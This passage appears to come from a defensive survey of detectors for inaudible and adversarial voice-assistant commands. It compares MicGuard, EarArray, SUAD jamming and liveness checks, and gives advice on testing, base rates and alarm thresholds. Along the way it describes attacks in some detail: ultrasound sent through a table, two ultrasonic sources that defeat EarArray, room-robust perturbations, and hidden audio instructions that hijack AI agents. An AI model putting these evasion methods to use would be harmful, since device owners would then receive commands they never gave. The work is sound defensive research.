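In *MicGuard*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024) extended the approach to lasers and electromagnetic interference, in which a radio signal creates a voltage in the microphone's circuits or wires. They trained their detector on public recordings of normal audio and tested it on 16 devices, including phones, tablets, recording microphones and bare sensors. The average AUC was 0.98.

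MicGuard first looks for a constant tone left by the carrier. A microphone's filter weakens ultrasound gradually instead of blocking it completely, so part of a strong carrier can reach the converter. A converter that takes $f_s$ samples a second cannot represent frequencies above $f_s/2$, and records a tone of frequency $f$ at

$$f_a = |f - m f_s|,$$

where $m$ is the whole number that brings the result below $f_s/2$. At 48,000 samples a second, a 32 kHz carrier appears at 16 kHz and a 40 kHz carrier at 8 kHz. On a graph of frequency against time, the tone is a straight horizontal line.

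An iPhone XR and two recording microphones showed this line under ultrasonic attack, but an iPhone 6s did not. Laser attacks leave the line only if the attacker switches the beam on and off at a carrier frequency. Varying the beam's brightness smoothly needs no carrier, so it leaves no line. Electromagnetic attacks also left none. MicGuard therefore uses the line only to reject some attacks quickly.

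MicGuard passes the remaining recordings to a network that looks for "spectral chaos." Microphone circuits are designed for audible sound, and forcing other signals through them adds stray harmonics and other disorder to the spectrum. MicGuard measures this disorder with a form of entropy and compares the result with a stored memory of normal audio.

The two AUCs do not show that NormDetect is the better detector, since MicGuard was tested against more kinds of attack and on different devices. Averages can also hide poor performance on a particular device. Harmless audio, such as a recording from a cheap headset or a badly compressed call, might differ enough from the training recordings to look abnormal, so builders should test such recordings before choosing a threshold.

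### Add a sensor

A microphone designed for ultrasound could detect the carrier directly. Roy and colleagues considered this sufficient against ultrasonic commands and developed LipRead for devices without such a microphone. *DolphinAttack* suggested adding a circuit before the low-pass filter that detects ultrasound whose strength varies like a voice, recovers the hidden command and subtracts it. It also suggested microphones that respond less to ultrasound, and noted that the iPhone 6 Plus already resisted the attack well. None of these changes would stop an obfuscated command, because it is audible.

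A motion sensor can help detect audible attacks. *Defending against Thru barrier Stealthy Voice Attacks via Cross Domain Sensing* (2023) describes a defence against commands played from the other side of a barrier. It uses two recordings, one from the voice assistant and one from a device the user wears, such as a smartwatch. The wearable replays the sound through its speaker, and its accelerometer, which normally detects movement, measures the vibrations that travel through the device.

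A barrier weakens some frequencies more than others, so it changes some speech sounds more. The system selects the most affected sounds and uses the vibrations to measure how similar the two recordings are. An accelerometer captures sound very differently from a microphone. At 200 samples a second, for example, it records a 1,030 Hz vibration as 30 Hz, through the same folding that moves an ultrasonic carrier.

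The equal error rate was below 4% for four kinds of attack: obfuscated commands, replayed recordings of the user, synthetic imitations of the user's voice, and other people's voices. LipRead would probably miss all four because they are audible.

The wearable system relies on the barrier, however, so the result does not show that it can recognise an obfuscated command from a television in the same room. The user also has to be wearing a suitable device. The assistant would have to wait for the replay before acting, and the replay takes at least as long as the command itself unless the system replays only parts of it.

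### Ultrasound through a table

Detectors designed for airborne ultrasound rely on assumptions about where the attacker is. In *SUAD*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) attacked phones through the table beneath them. A small transmitter fixed to the underside makes the table vibrate at ultrasonic frequencies, and the vibrations pass into the air near the phone's microphone. The attacker needs access to the table beforehand, but does not need a clear line of sight or to be nearby during the attack.

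Different frequencies travel through a solid at different speeds, which smears the command. SUAD compensates for this using the table's material and the distance to the phone. It woke the assistant with a median success rate above 89.8% on six phones, while an earlier table attack from 2020 reached at most 74%. The distance at which half the commands still worked ranged from 113 cm on fibreboard to 158 cm on wood. The training data included the same table materials as the tests, so the attack may work less well on other materials.

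EarArray's classifier was trained on sources around and above the device. Ultrasound from below could produce a different pattern of levels, and none of the four directions EarArray reports would point to the transmitter. Placing objects on the table made an airborne attack fail more often but hardly affected the attacks through the table.

The attack also weakens LipRead's assumption that the attacker is outside the house and cannot measure the sound's path to the device. The table attacker uses six microphones to locate the phone from the sound of someone putting it down, and may have days to study the path. That could make the squared copy easier to cancel, although the SUAD team did not try this.

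Unless the attacker removes it, some evidence should remain. The phone's microphone still recovers the command by squaring the signal, so the traces LipRead describes should be present. The attack used a 21 kHz carrier, which a converter taking 48,000 samples a second can record directly if the filter lets enough of it through. A detector would have to look for the carrier before the device reduces the audio to the 16,000 samples a second that many recognisers use. The SUAD team ran no detector against the attack, so these predictions are untested.

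### Jam the command instead of detecting it

The SUAD team's defence jams ultrasonic commands without raising an alarm. The phone's speaker continuously plays a jamming signal on an 18 kHz carrier. During an ultrasonic attack, the microphone's distortion mixes the attack's carrier with the jamming signal, and some of the result overlaps the recovered command. Without an attack there is no second carrier, so the jamming signal should stay at around 18 kHz and not interfere with ordinary speech.

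The defence blocked more than 98% of attempts with each of three attacks, one through the air and two through a table, from 50 cm away. The phone still recognised spoken commands. The paper takes the blocking rate as a sign of few false positives, but only the test with spoken commands shows whether the defence interferes with normal use.

The team reports that the defence worked slightly better at higher carrier frequencies. This is surprising because mixing two carriers moves the jamming signal to the difference between their frequencies. That difference is 3 kHz for a 21 kHz attack, which is within the range of speech, but 22 kHz for a 40 kHz attack, which a recogniser would normally discard. Other distortions may explain the result, but a builder should test high carrier frequencies separately.

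Constant jamming has side effects too. The *DolphinAttack* team avoided 18 to 20 kHz in their attacks because children can hear those frequencies. The EarArray paper objects to defences that constantly emit ultrasound because of reported headaches, nausea and hearing loss, and because the ultrasound may repel pets.

The SUAD team prefers jamming partly because a detector may raise the alarm only after the command has run, or may respond by switching off the microphone. A device can avoid both problems by holding each command until the check finishes and rejecting only those that fail. This adds a delay, but it also lets the device alert its owner to an attempted attack.

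### Hardware, coverage and weaknesses

| Method | Hardware needed | Attacks tested | Known or likely weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LipRead | One microphone that records below 50 Hz | Ultrasonic commands | Rumble filters; an attacker who can cancel the squared copy |
| *DolphinAttack* classifier | One microphone | One ultrasonic phrase | Only 14 test recordings; distortion varies by device |
| NormDetect | One microphone | Ultrasonic commands | About 2% false alarms when it misses 2% of attacks |
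| MicGuard | One microphone | Ultrasound, lasers and electromagnetic interference | Carrier line often absent; unusual benign audio may look hostile |
| Wearable vibration check | A wearable with a microphone, speaker and accelerometer | Four kinds of audible attack through barriers | No barrier effect if the source is in the same room |
| SUAD jamming | A speaker that can play 18 kHz | Ultrasound through air and tables | No alarm; constant sound that children may hear |

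## Test the detector in the rooms and on the devices where it will run

EarArray's 99% accuracy was measured in one office with about 55 dB of background noise, on microphone arrays that Zhang and colleagues built. Someone who wants to run the detector in a kitchen, on a commercial speaker, has to guess how much that figure will change. The team varied enough conditions to partly inform that guess. For detectors that compare transcripts, there is much less evidence to go on, because most tests of them did not play the audio aloud in a room.

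### EarArray's results by condition

Twenty men and five women, all volunteers in their twenties, read the five commands. The team changed one condition at a time, usually with the source 60 cm from the device.

| Condition | What the team varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Source 30, 60, 100, 200 or 300 cm away | No clear change in TPR or FPR |
| Direction | Steps of 30 degrees around and over the device | Close to 100%; slightly more false alarms at two angles |
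| Noise | Five recorded scenes, 55 to 85 dB | Slightly lower TPR, same FPR |
| Loudness of the attack | 98.7 dB and upwards | Accuracy 96.5% to 100% |
| Obstacle | A cylinder the size of the device, placed in the way | Accuracy 97.7% at one position, up to 100% elsewhere |
| Walls | A corner 0 to 60 cm from the device | Accuracy 97.8% to 100% |
| Fewer microphones | Three, on a phone-shaped block | Accuracy above 96.8% |
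| Two ultrasonic sources | Both 60 cm away, on opposite sides | Accuracy 91.1%, TPR 85.7% |

The distance result fits shadowing as the main cause, since moving the source back does not remove the shadow. The tests stopped at 300 cm because the ultrasound was too weak at that distance to deliver a working command. But the team limited its transmitter to 1 watt, and the best ultrasonic attacks have reached more than twice as far, so attacks from across a large room remain untested.

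For the noise test, the team played recordings of a street, a restaurant, an office, a car and a shopping mall. Noise that reaches every microphone at about the same level makes their relative powers more alike, which obscures the shadow. In the invented example used earlier to explain EarArray's features, the strongest microphone had a power of 1.00 and the weakest 0.02 during an attack, a range of 0.98. Adding noise with a power of 0.5 to every microphone and rescaling so that the strongest is 1 again reduces that range to 0.65. The range for the voice in the same example drops from 0.25 to 0.17. The gap between the two ranges shrinks mainly because the attack starts to look like a voice, which fits a lower TPR with an unchanged FPR. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that the TPR dropped because high-frequency sounds in the noise made the levels uneven, but that should cause false alarms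 rather than missed attacks.

Walls also fill in the shadow by reflecting ultrasound onto the far side of the device. The effect is small because the reflection travels farther than the direct sound. With a wall 60 cm behind the device and the source 60 cm in front, even a perfect reflection would arrive roughly 10 dB weaker than the direct sound, and the microphone's squaring doubles that difference to about 20 dB. A closer wall returns a stronger reflection, but the device blocks more of the beam before it reaches the wall.

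The paper does not explain the dip to 97.7% with the obstacle. Ultrasound bending around both edges of the cylinder may have reached the device from two sides, or the dip may be due to chance. Accuracy also fell to 96.5% at one loudness and returned to 100% at higher ones, with no obvious physical cause, so a difference of two or three points between conditions probably does not mean much.

With two sources, one attack in seven got through, which is too many to dismiss in that way. Each source covers the side that the other leaves in acoustic shadow. Accuracy was lowest when the two sources were equally far from the device, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the two signals arriving at the same level. An attacker could presumably get the same effect from unequal distances by turning up the farther source. The team did not test this or try surrounding the device with three or four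 sources.

The phone-shaped block had microphones on its top edge, back and bottom edge. Accuracy was lowest for sound arriving from 120 to 150 degrees, where the team thinks the sound levels at the three microphones differed least. The block is only 1 cm thick, less than one wavelength at 25 kHz. Sound that meets it edge-on should bend around it fairly easily, so the block probably casts a weaker acoustic shadow than a cylinder 10 cm wide.

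### Flat arrays and locked channels

None of these results comes from a commercial device. Four of the cylinder's five microphones were around its side, so at least one was usually in shadow. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed five smart speakers, including the Amazon Echo and Google Home, and all five had their two to seven microphones on the top surface. (The paper's introduction cites the Echo as an example of microphones in different planes, which contradicts its own survey.)

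On a flat top, sound from the side reaches every microphone without passing through or around much of the device. The remaining difference in level between microphones comes largely from the sound spreading out. For microphones 7 cm apart and a source 60 cm away, that difference is about 1 dB for a voice and 2 dB for a recovered ultrasonic command, which is small for a detector to rely on. But LipRead separated attacks from speech by comparing levels on microphones 7.3 cm apart, so a flat array may provide more evidence than this rough calculation suggests. It still needs its own test, because the cylinder's 99% doesn't show how well a flat array will work.

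Phones are better suited, since most have microphones on several sides, but their software may limit which channels an app can record. When the team wrote its paper, the iPhone XS could record stereo only in videos, and apps on most Android phones could record two channels but not every microphone separately. A manufacturer can read all the channels, because its own voice assistant already uses them. An outside developer should check whether the target device provides them before collecting training data.

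### What playback does to speech and to an attack

A file fed directly to a recogniser arrives exactly as its maker left it. Playing it through a loudspeaker and recording it in a room changes it. If $x$ is the original speech, $\delta$ the perturbation and $n$ the background noise, the recording is approximately

$$y = h * (x + \delta) + n = h * x + h * \delta + n,$$

where $h$ is the impulse response, the recording that a single sharp click would produce. It combines the loudspeaker, the room and the microphone. The operation $*$, called convolution, replaces every instant of the original with a scaled copy of that response and adds up the copies. If echoes last 0.4 seconds, a 25-millisecond window of the recording contains traces of the 16 windows before it. A small loudspeaker also weakens the lowest frequencies, and the microphone has peaks and dips of its own.

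Speech and perturbation go through the same $h$, but it harms the speech less, because recognisers learn from recordings made in many rooms, whereas an attacker tunes an ordinary perturbation to one exact waveform. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) tested both speech and attacks in simulated rooms. The word error rate of Google's Lingvo recogniser on ordinary speech rose to 15.42%. Two attacks not designed for rooms, including Carlini and Wagner's, succeeded 0% of the time, while a version designed to survive echo succeeded more than 60% of the time.

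This can mislead anyone testing a detector through the air. Ordinary perturbations mostly stop working, so a detector that flags them is flagging harmless clips. Many detectors expose attacks by changing the waveform, but the attacks that still work can survive such changes. Echo also lowers the recogniser's confidence in benign speech, which causes more false alarms.

Simulated rooms are a useful first step but a poor substitute for real ones. In *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), perturbations that usually worked with simulated echo had only minimal success in a real office, partly because loudspeakers and microphones colour the sound differently. The amount of echo doesn't predict the result either, so a builder can't assume that an echoey room is safe. *Imperio* (2019) reports attacks in an office of about 31 square metres, a meeting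 room of 38 and a lecture room of 77. To the team's surprise, the attacks worked best in the lecture room, which had the longest echo.

### Transcript-based detectors through the air

Cheng and colleagues fed all their commands directly to the recognisers, as is typical of the transcript comparisons described earlier. The most useful exception is the logit-noising experiment by Park and colleagues, who tested their own detector and three others on both direct files and clips played through the air. They tested one of those three, temporal dependency, with two cut points. Each cell below gives the share of 500 attacks missed, then the share of 500 benign clips wrongly flagged.

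| Detector | Carlini–Wagner attack, fed directly | Attack built for rooms, played through air |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering the audio | 0% / 0% | 98.6% / 0% |
| Temporal dependency, cut at 1/2 | 14.2% / 1.2% | 58.8% / 5.4% |
| Temporal dependency, cut at 4/5 | 7.8% / 0.6% | 61.2% / 0.6% |
| Adding simulated echo | 0% / 0% | 10.6% / 2.0% |
| Logit noising | 0% / 0% | 1.4% / 0.6% |

Three of the four methods look perfect on direct files. Someone choosing on that evidence might well pick the filter because it is simple to run, but it missed nearly everything in the second test.

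A smaller test on 16 finished samples of Metamorph, another attack built for playback, supported the same conclusion. The filter missed all 16, temporal dependency missed 11 or 9 depending on the threshold, added echo missed 7, and logit noising missed 1.

The table's right-hand column, however, uses a different attack as well as a different route to the recogniser, so it cannot show how much of the loss comes from the room and how much from the attack's robustness. Feeding the clips made for room playback directly into the recogniser would have separated the two effects. WaveGuard's filter caught every clip of another attack built for room playback, so the failure may also be specific to this attack or this filter.

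The test setting also favoured the team's own detector. They chose the noise level and the alarm threshold using 50 of their over-the-air adversarial recordings and 50 benign ones made the same way. They then tested the detector, apparently with the same loudspeaker and phone in the same small room. The result is therefore little evidence of how well the detector would work in a room it has not been tuned for. The test may have been too hard in one respect, because the benign clips also came out of a loudspeaker, whereas a real user's voice passes only through the room and the microphone.

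Park and colleagues' direct-file tests also found that false alarms were more common on shorter commands. Temporal dependency with a cut at one half falsely flagged 1.2% of benign clips that averaged 4.6 seconds and 23% of those that averaged 2.2 seconds.

### Losses with new rooms, people and devices

The easiest way to measure how much worse a detector performs in an unfamiliar setting is to train it in one place and test it, unchanged, in another. Meng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Your Microphone Array Retains Your Identity*, did this for ArrayID, a liveness detector that uses a smart speaker's circular microphone array to try to distinguish a live human voice from sound played through a loudspeaker. In the main test, with 20 users and 14 loudspeakers, ArrayID was 99.84% accurate.

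| Change from the main test | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Another distance, between 1.2 and 2.4 m | At least 99.41% |
| Talker facing left, right or away from the speaker | 99.31% to 99.74% |
| A different room | 99.30% |
| Talker walking | 98.2% |
| White noise at 45 dB (training was at 30 dB) | 98.8% |
| White noise at 65 dB | 86.3% |
| A user who was not in the training data | 92.97% on average, 74.53% for the worst |

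In the new room, the error rate rose more than fourfold, from 0.16% to 0.70%, although the change looks small in this table. The test covered only one new room, with 10 talkers and one type of loudspeaker. New people had a much larger effect. The detector was still more than 95% accurate for 11 of the 20 users when it had never heard them, so the average hides a few people for whom it worked badly. With noise at 65 dB, about the level of the voice in LipRead's household tests, the detector was wrong on more than one sample in eight.

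EarArray seemed to tolerate much louder noise. An ultrasonic shadow is a bigger effect than the difference between a mouth and a loudspeaker, so hiding it probably takes more noise. The two teams also used different kinds of noise.

ArrayID's success raises a problem for EarArray's tests, in which all the benign commands came from a loudspeaker. ArrayID's main feature, the standard deviation of the sound levels (on a logarithmic scale) across the microphones, is close to one that EarArray uses. If such a feature helps to separate live voices from loudspeakers, live voices may not produce the same values as EarArray's loudspeaker. Zhang's team labelled commands from a small Bluetooth speaker as benign, while Meng's team labelled such commands as attacks. A boundary learned from loudspeakers could therefore be wrong for live voices, and only a test with live talkers would reveal it.

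Moving to a different collection of recordings can increase errors even more. *Void*, a liveness detector, had an equal error rate of 0.3% on its developers' own 255,173 samples and 11.6% on 18,030 public ones. The public set had fewer people but roughly twice as many recording devices. Meng and colleagues rebuilt Void and measured an accuracy of 98.81% on their own collection and 84.37% on a public one recorded partly outdoors and in vehicles. Rooms, people and equipment changed together in these comparisons, so the drop in performance can't be attributed to any one of them.

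Hardware alone can remove the feature a detector relies on. LipRead relies on a lopsided waveform, which Zhang and colleagues report was a valid sign of an attack on a Samsung Galaxy S6 Edge+ but not on an iPhone 4s or an iPhone SE. LipRead's published tests used Samsung S6 phones. Li and colleagues tested NormDetect on 24 devices, which is therefore a strength of their work.

### A test plan

The table lists what a test should vary. The ranges are judgements based on the results above, and a builder should adjust them to the product.

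| Factor | What to include | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Rooms | At least five, from a small tiled room to a large furnished one, with the device in the open, by a wall and in a corner | Echo fills in shadows and blurs speech |
| Distances | 30 cm, 1 m and 3 m, plus a few centimetres for phones; attacks from as far away as they still work | Very close voices have uneven levels too |
| Noise | 30, 45, 55, 65 and 75 dB; both steady noise and other people talking, from several directions | Small differences vanish first |
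| Talkers | Live adults and children with a range of accents, some walking or facing away | Transcripts are less stable when the recogniser struggles with a voice |
| Devices | The production model, several units of it, and other models if the detector will run on them | Microphones differ in sensitivity and distortion |
| Commands | From one word to a full sentence | Short transcripts cause more false alarms |
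| Attacks | Each type the product may face, including two ultrasonic sources and perturbations built for rooms | Detectors often fail on one attack while catching the rest |

Testing every combination is rarely practical. Five rooms, three distances, four noise levels and four devices make 240 combinations. If 20 people said five commands in each, that would produce 24,000 recordings, or about 20 hours of audio at three seconds per recording. Recording on all four devices at once cuts the speaking time to five hours. Testers can also reduce the number of recordings by starting from an ordinary setting and changing one factor at a time, then adding some random combinations to catch factors that are harmless separately but not together, such as background noise and a position in the corner of a room.

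The hostile recordings need extra care.

1. Play each attack in the room and check that the recogniser still outputs the attacker's command. Report the ones that fail separately, and do not count them as detections.
2. Feed the same file directly to the recogniser as well. Comparing the two results shows what the room did.
3. Play some benign speech through the attack's loudspeaker too. If the detector flags those clips but passes live speech, it has probably learned to recognise the loudspeaker.
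4. Save every microphone channel before the device combines or filters them, so that a later version of the detector can use the same recordings.

How the recordings are divided matters as much as how many there are. A random split puts the same room, the same phone and often the same person in both the training and test sets, so the detector can score well by memorizing them. The team should instead hold out whole rooms. With five rooms, this means training on four, setting the threshold on those four, testing on the fifth, and repeating until each room has been the test room. Devices and people should be held out the same way. No part of an utterance should appear in both sets, even if the team replayed it at another distance or cut it into overlapping windows.

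The results should include the worst room, the worst device and the worst talker alongside the average. ArrayID's average of 92.97% for new users looks tolerable, but the figure for one of them was only 74.53%. Each room, device and talker also needs enough recordings to give a reliable rate.

With a small set of saved recordings and a fixed loudspeaker position, testers can repeat the same test after each software update. An update that changes the device's noise suppression or how it combines its microphones also changes the audio the detector receives, which can raise or lower the false positive rate even if the detector is unchanged.

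## Read the reported rates and set the alarm threshold

Papers on these detectors report results in different measures. When Chen and colleagues tested ways to detect hidden instructions in audio, they reported true and false positive rates for the model's review of its own answer, AUC for masking, and precision and recall for the attention measure. The methods can't be ranked by these figures because the figures measure different things.

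| Figure | Question it answers | What a builder still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | What share of all test clips did the detector label correctly? | How the errors divide into missed attacks and false alarms |
| AUC | How often does a hostile clip score higher than a benign one? | A threshold, and the TPR and FPR at that threshold |
| Precision | What share of the alarms in the test were real? | The share of test clips that were hostile |
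| TPR | What share of the attacks did the detector catch? | The FPR at the same threshold |

On a test with equal numbers of hostile and benign clips, 99% accuracy means the miss rate and the FPR add up to 2%, so the FPR could be anywhere from 0 to 2%. Someone who gives 20 commands a day would get no false alarms in the best case and one every two or three days in the worst. Accuracy is even less informative in real use. If one command in 10,000 is hostile, a device that never raises an alarm is 99.99% accurate.

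Detectors with the same AUC can also catch very different shares of attacks at a low false positive rate. Suppose one detector scores 1% of hostile clips below every benign clip and ranks everything else correctly. Its AUC is 0.99, and it can catch 99% of attacks with no false alarms. Another scores 1% of benign clips above every hostile clip and ranks the rest correctly. Its AUC is also 0.99, but it cannot catch any attacks without a false positive rate of at least 1%. In the WaveGuard tests by Hussain and colleagues, downsampling and LPC had the same AUC against the universal attack, but their accuracy differed by five percentage points.

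The equal error rate corresponds to a real threshold, but devices should seldom use that threshold. *Voice Spoofing Countermeasures* (2022) calls this metric inappropriate for systems such as telephone banking, where attacks are rare.

### When attacks are rare

To predict how a detector will behave in use, a builder needs its TPR, its FPR at the same threshold, and the base rate, which is the share of incoming commands that are hostile. If the base rate is $\pi$, the precision is

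$$\frac{\pi\,TPR}{\pi\,TPR + (1-\pi)\,FPR}.$$

If a detector has a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%, and one command in 10,000 is an attack, then a million commands include 100 attacks, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 benign commands, which adds 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about one in 100.

At 20 commands a day, the user would get a false alarm about every five days and an attack about every 500 days. By the time the first real alarm came, the user would probably have dismissed about 100 false ones.

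Half the alarms are real when $(1-\pi)\,FPR = \pi\,TPR$. In this example, that requires an FPR of 0.0099%, or about one in 10,000, which is roughly the base rate. The table shows the precision for other combinations of base rate and FPR, with the TPR held at 99%.

| Share of commands that are hostile | FPR 1% | FPR 0.1% | FPR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
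| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 9% | 50% |
| **Days between false alarms at 20 commands a day** | **5** | **50** | **500** |

A better TPR would hardly help. Raising it from 99% to 100% adds one real alarm per million commands.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about computer intrusion detection in 2000. According to *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022), his example was a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a test with a 1% FPR. That paper's own detector of malicious computer commands produced far more false positives on real data than its developers expected, and they later attributed this to the rarity of attacks. Erbacher argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) that the field still has no clear idea how low a "low" false alarm rate has to be.

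A published precision usually comes from a test in which about half the clips are hostile, so a builder has to convert it. With equal numbers of hostile and benign clips,

$$FPR = TPR \times \frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}.$$

For Chen's attention measure, this gives the FPR of about 2% mentioned earlier. If one input in 10,000 were an attack, the measure's precision would fall from 98% to about 0.5%.

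Nobody knows the real base rate exactly, so *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates.

The reported rates also depend on the kind of benign audio tested. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) evaluates programs that look for signs of an attack in an AI agent's record of actions. One had an AUC of 0.879 but a precision of only 7.6% when 2% of sessions were attacks. Its precision was 11.7% with only ordinary benign sessions and 3.9% with only the hardest ones. A voice detector may show a similar gap between clear adult speech and a child talking over a television, so a report should give the FPR for each.

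### What a small test can prove

A detector that raises no false alarms in a test may still have an FPR well above zero. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of getting through $n$ benign clips without a false alarm is $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives a reasonable upper limit on the rate:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 500 clips, the limit is 0.6%, which would mean a false alarm about every eight days at 20 commands a day. Five false alarms in 500 clips give a measured FPR of 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be between 0.3% and 2.3%.

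Abbasi and colleagues show how to report a test with no false alarms. One of their detectors raised none on 825 benign sessions. They reported an FPR of at most 0.4% and, at a 2% attack rate, a precision of at least 77%. Treating the FPR as zero would have given a precision of 100%.

A team needs about 30,000 benign clips without a false alarm to show that the FPR is below 0.01%. The clips also need to be reasonably independent. If the team cuts all 30,000 from the speech of ten people, it learns little about the FPR for an eleventh person whose accent the recogniser handles badly.

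It may be easier to run the detector silently in real homes, with the users' consent, and count how often it would have raised an alarm. If the FPR is well above the base rate of attacks, nearly every alarm is false, so the share of commands flagged is a good estimate of the FPR. A hundred homes with 20 commands a day each produce 30,000 commands in 15 days. The builder still has to play attacks to measure the TPR.

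### Choose the threshold on separate recordings

Suppose a team has 50 benign clips and sets the threshold just above the highest score among them. The FPR on those clips is 0% for any detector. A new clip from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 51, so it has a 1 in 51 chance of scoring highest, and the expected FPR on new clips is about 2%. If the team also tries several versions of the detector on the same clips and reports the best, the gap between the reported FPR and the FPR on new clips can grow further.

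Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences. In 73% of them, information that would not be available in practice had at least partly influenced the training, for example because the team had used the test data in earlier experiments. For thresholds, the remedy is simple:

1. Train the detector on one set of recordings.
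2. Choose the threshold on a second set, then freeze it.
3. Run the detector on a third set, and report the TPR and FPR at the frozen threshold.

The FPR in the third step will rarely match the target exactly, so a report should give both rates. *PASA* (2024) notes this mismatch for detectors of adversarial images.

The second set also has to be large enough for the target FPR. With 50 benign clips, as in the WaveGuard tests, a team can't reliably set a threshold for an FPR below about 2%. A target of 0.01% takes well over 10,000 clips, because even in a set of 10,000, the team would expect only one benign clip above the right threshold.

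Even a properly chosen threshold can fail when conditions change. Abbasi and colleagues trained a detector on four kinds of task and tested it on a fifth, holding out a different kind in each of five runs. The detector still ranked attacks well, with AUCs of 0.904 to 0.959. But with the threshold frozen, its FPR rose from 0.1% to between 4.6% and 10.6% on three of the tasks, and on another it caught only 34.5% of attacks. The AUC alone would not have revealed either problem. For a voice detector, a new room or microphone could have the same effect.

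### What an alarm costs

The best threshold depends on what the device does after an alarm. Speech security researchers combine errors into one number by multiplying each error rate by its cost and by how often that kind of input occurs, then adding the results. For a detector of hostile commands, the expected cost per command is

$$\pi\,C_{attack}\,(1-TPR) + (1-\pi)\,C_{alarm}\,FPR,$$

where $C_{attack}$ is the cost of a successful attack and $C_{alarm}$ the cost of a false alarm. The words in that literature can mislead. In *Optimizing Tandem Speaker Verification and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2022), a "miss" is a genuine speaker whom the system rejects, which in a detector's terms is a false alarm.

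Suppose a detector has three thresholds. The low one gives a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%, the middle one 95% and 0.1%, and the high one 80% and 0.01%. The table shows the expected loss over 10,000 commands, one of them hostile, if a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 unit.

| Cost of a successful attack | Low threshold | Middle threshold | High threshold | No detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (a song the user did not want) | 100 | 10.5 | **3** | 10 |
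| 1,000 (an unwanted purchase) | 110 | **60** | 201 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 (an unlocked door) | **200** | 510 | 2,001 | 10,000 |

For the unwanted song, the low threshold is ten times as bad as having no detector. A real detector should beat both of the dummy detectors that *t-DCF* (2018) describes, one that accepts everything and one that rejects everything.

A device can use a different threshold for each kind of command, or check only the dangerous ones. If one command in 50 unlocks a door or spends money, and attackers target only those, the base rate of attacks among them is one in 200 instead of one in 10,000. With a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%, about a third of the alarms would be real, and the user would get a false alarm about every 250 days.

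The simplest response to an alarm is to refuse the command. If the alarm was false, the user has to repeat the request, and the harm could be much greater if the command was a call for help. Refusing also lets the attacker try again. If the detector catches 90% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. The device should therefore block sensitive commands for a while after several alarms close together.

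Asking for confirmation takes the user a few seconds, so it allows a lower threshold than refusal does. There is a little evidence that it also hinders attackers. Voxtral-Mini, one of the models in Chen's experiments, often asked the user before sending an email. An attack that needed it to read and email the user's calendar succeeded in 59% of attempts, compared with 83% and 95% on two other models. These rates don't show how many users would have approved the email. For payments, Ho and colleagues favour confirmation through a second channel, and accept more false alarms there than on routine calls. They also point out that an alarm can't prevent an action that is already complete, so a test should record how much time was left between the alarm and the action's completion.

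Logging an alarm does not interrupt the user, but it lets the command run and leaves the provider to handle the false alarms. A service with a million users, each giving 20 commands a day, would log about 200,000 false alarms a day at an FPR of 1%. Staff could not review each one, but they could search the log for patterns, such as the same sound in many homes.

### Combining detectors

A device with two detectors can raise an alarm when either fires or only when both do. If their errors are independent, the rates for "either" are

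$$TPR = 1-(1-TPR_1)(1-TPR_2), \qquad FPR = 1-(1-FPR_1)(1-FPR_2),$$

and for "both" they are the products $TPR_1\,TPR_2$ and $FPR_1\,FPR_2$. The table applies this to two detectors that each have a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%.

| Rule | TPR | FPR | Precision at one attack in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Alarm if either fires | 99% | 1.99% | 0.5% |
| Alarm only if both fire | 81% | 0.01% | 45% |

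Requiring both detectors to fire works only if both can catch the same attack. EarArray and a transcript comparison catch different attacks, so requiring both would miss nearly every attack of either kind. The device has to raise an alarm when either one fires, and the false positive rates then roughly add up. To keep the total at 0.1%, each detector would need a rate of about 0.05%.

The detectors' errors are often not independent, either. A mumbled command in a noisy room can cause false alarms in two detectors that both compare transcripts. Suppose that when one detector in the table raises a false alarm, the other also does 30% of the time. The FPR for "both" is then 0.3%, 30 times the figure in the table, and precision drops from 45% to about 3%. Multiplying error rates, which assumes independence, is a common shortcut. *Tandem Assessment of Spoofing Countermeasures and Automatic Speaker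 Verification* (2020) uses it to combine a spoofing detector with a speaker verification system. A builder can avoid the assumption by running both detectors on the same recordings and counting how often both raise an alarm.

An attacker can also design one clip to pass both checks, so that their misses coincide. Tramèr and colleagues often found that they could break a defence with many components by defeating only one or two of them.

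The combined system also needs a rule for a detector that returns no result. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (Singh, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combined five scores from three detectors of AI-generated images. Three of the scores came from versions of one detector and failed together because they shared the step that prepares the image. When four scores were missing and the fifth indicated a real photograph, the system gave a 99.85% probability that the image was AI-generated. Requiring results from at least two different kinds of detector fixed this. An earlier version of the code made the opposite mistake by recording every failure as a confident "real". In a voice device, that mistake would let an attacker use any clip that crashed the detector.

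### What a sound adaptive test includes

The FPR is an average over ordinary speech, but the TPR depends on which attacks were tested. A real attacker will look for one that the detector misses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out standards for testing against such attackers. It is mainly about image classifiers, but most of its advice applies to audio.

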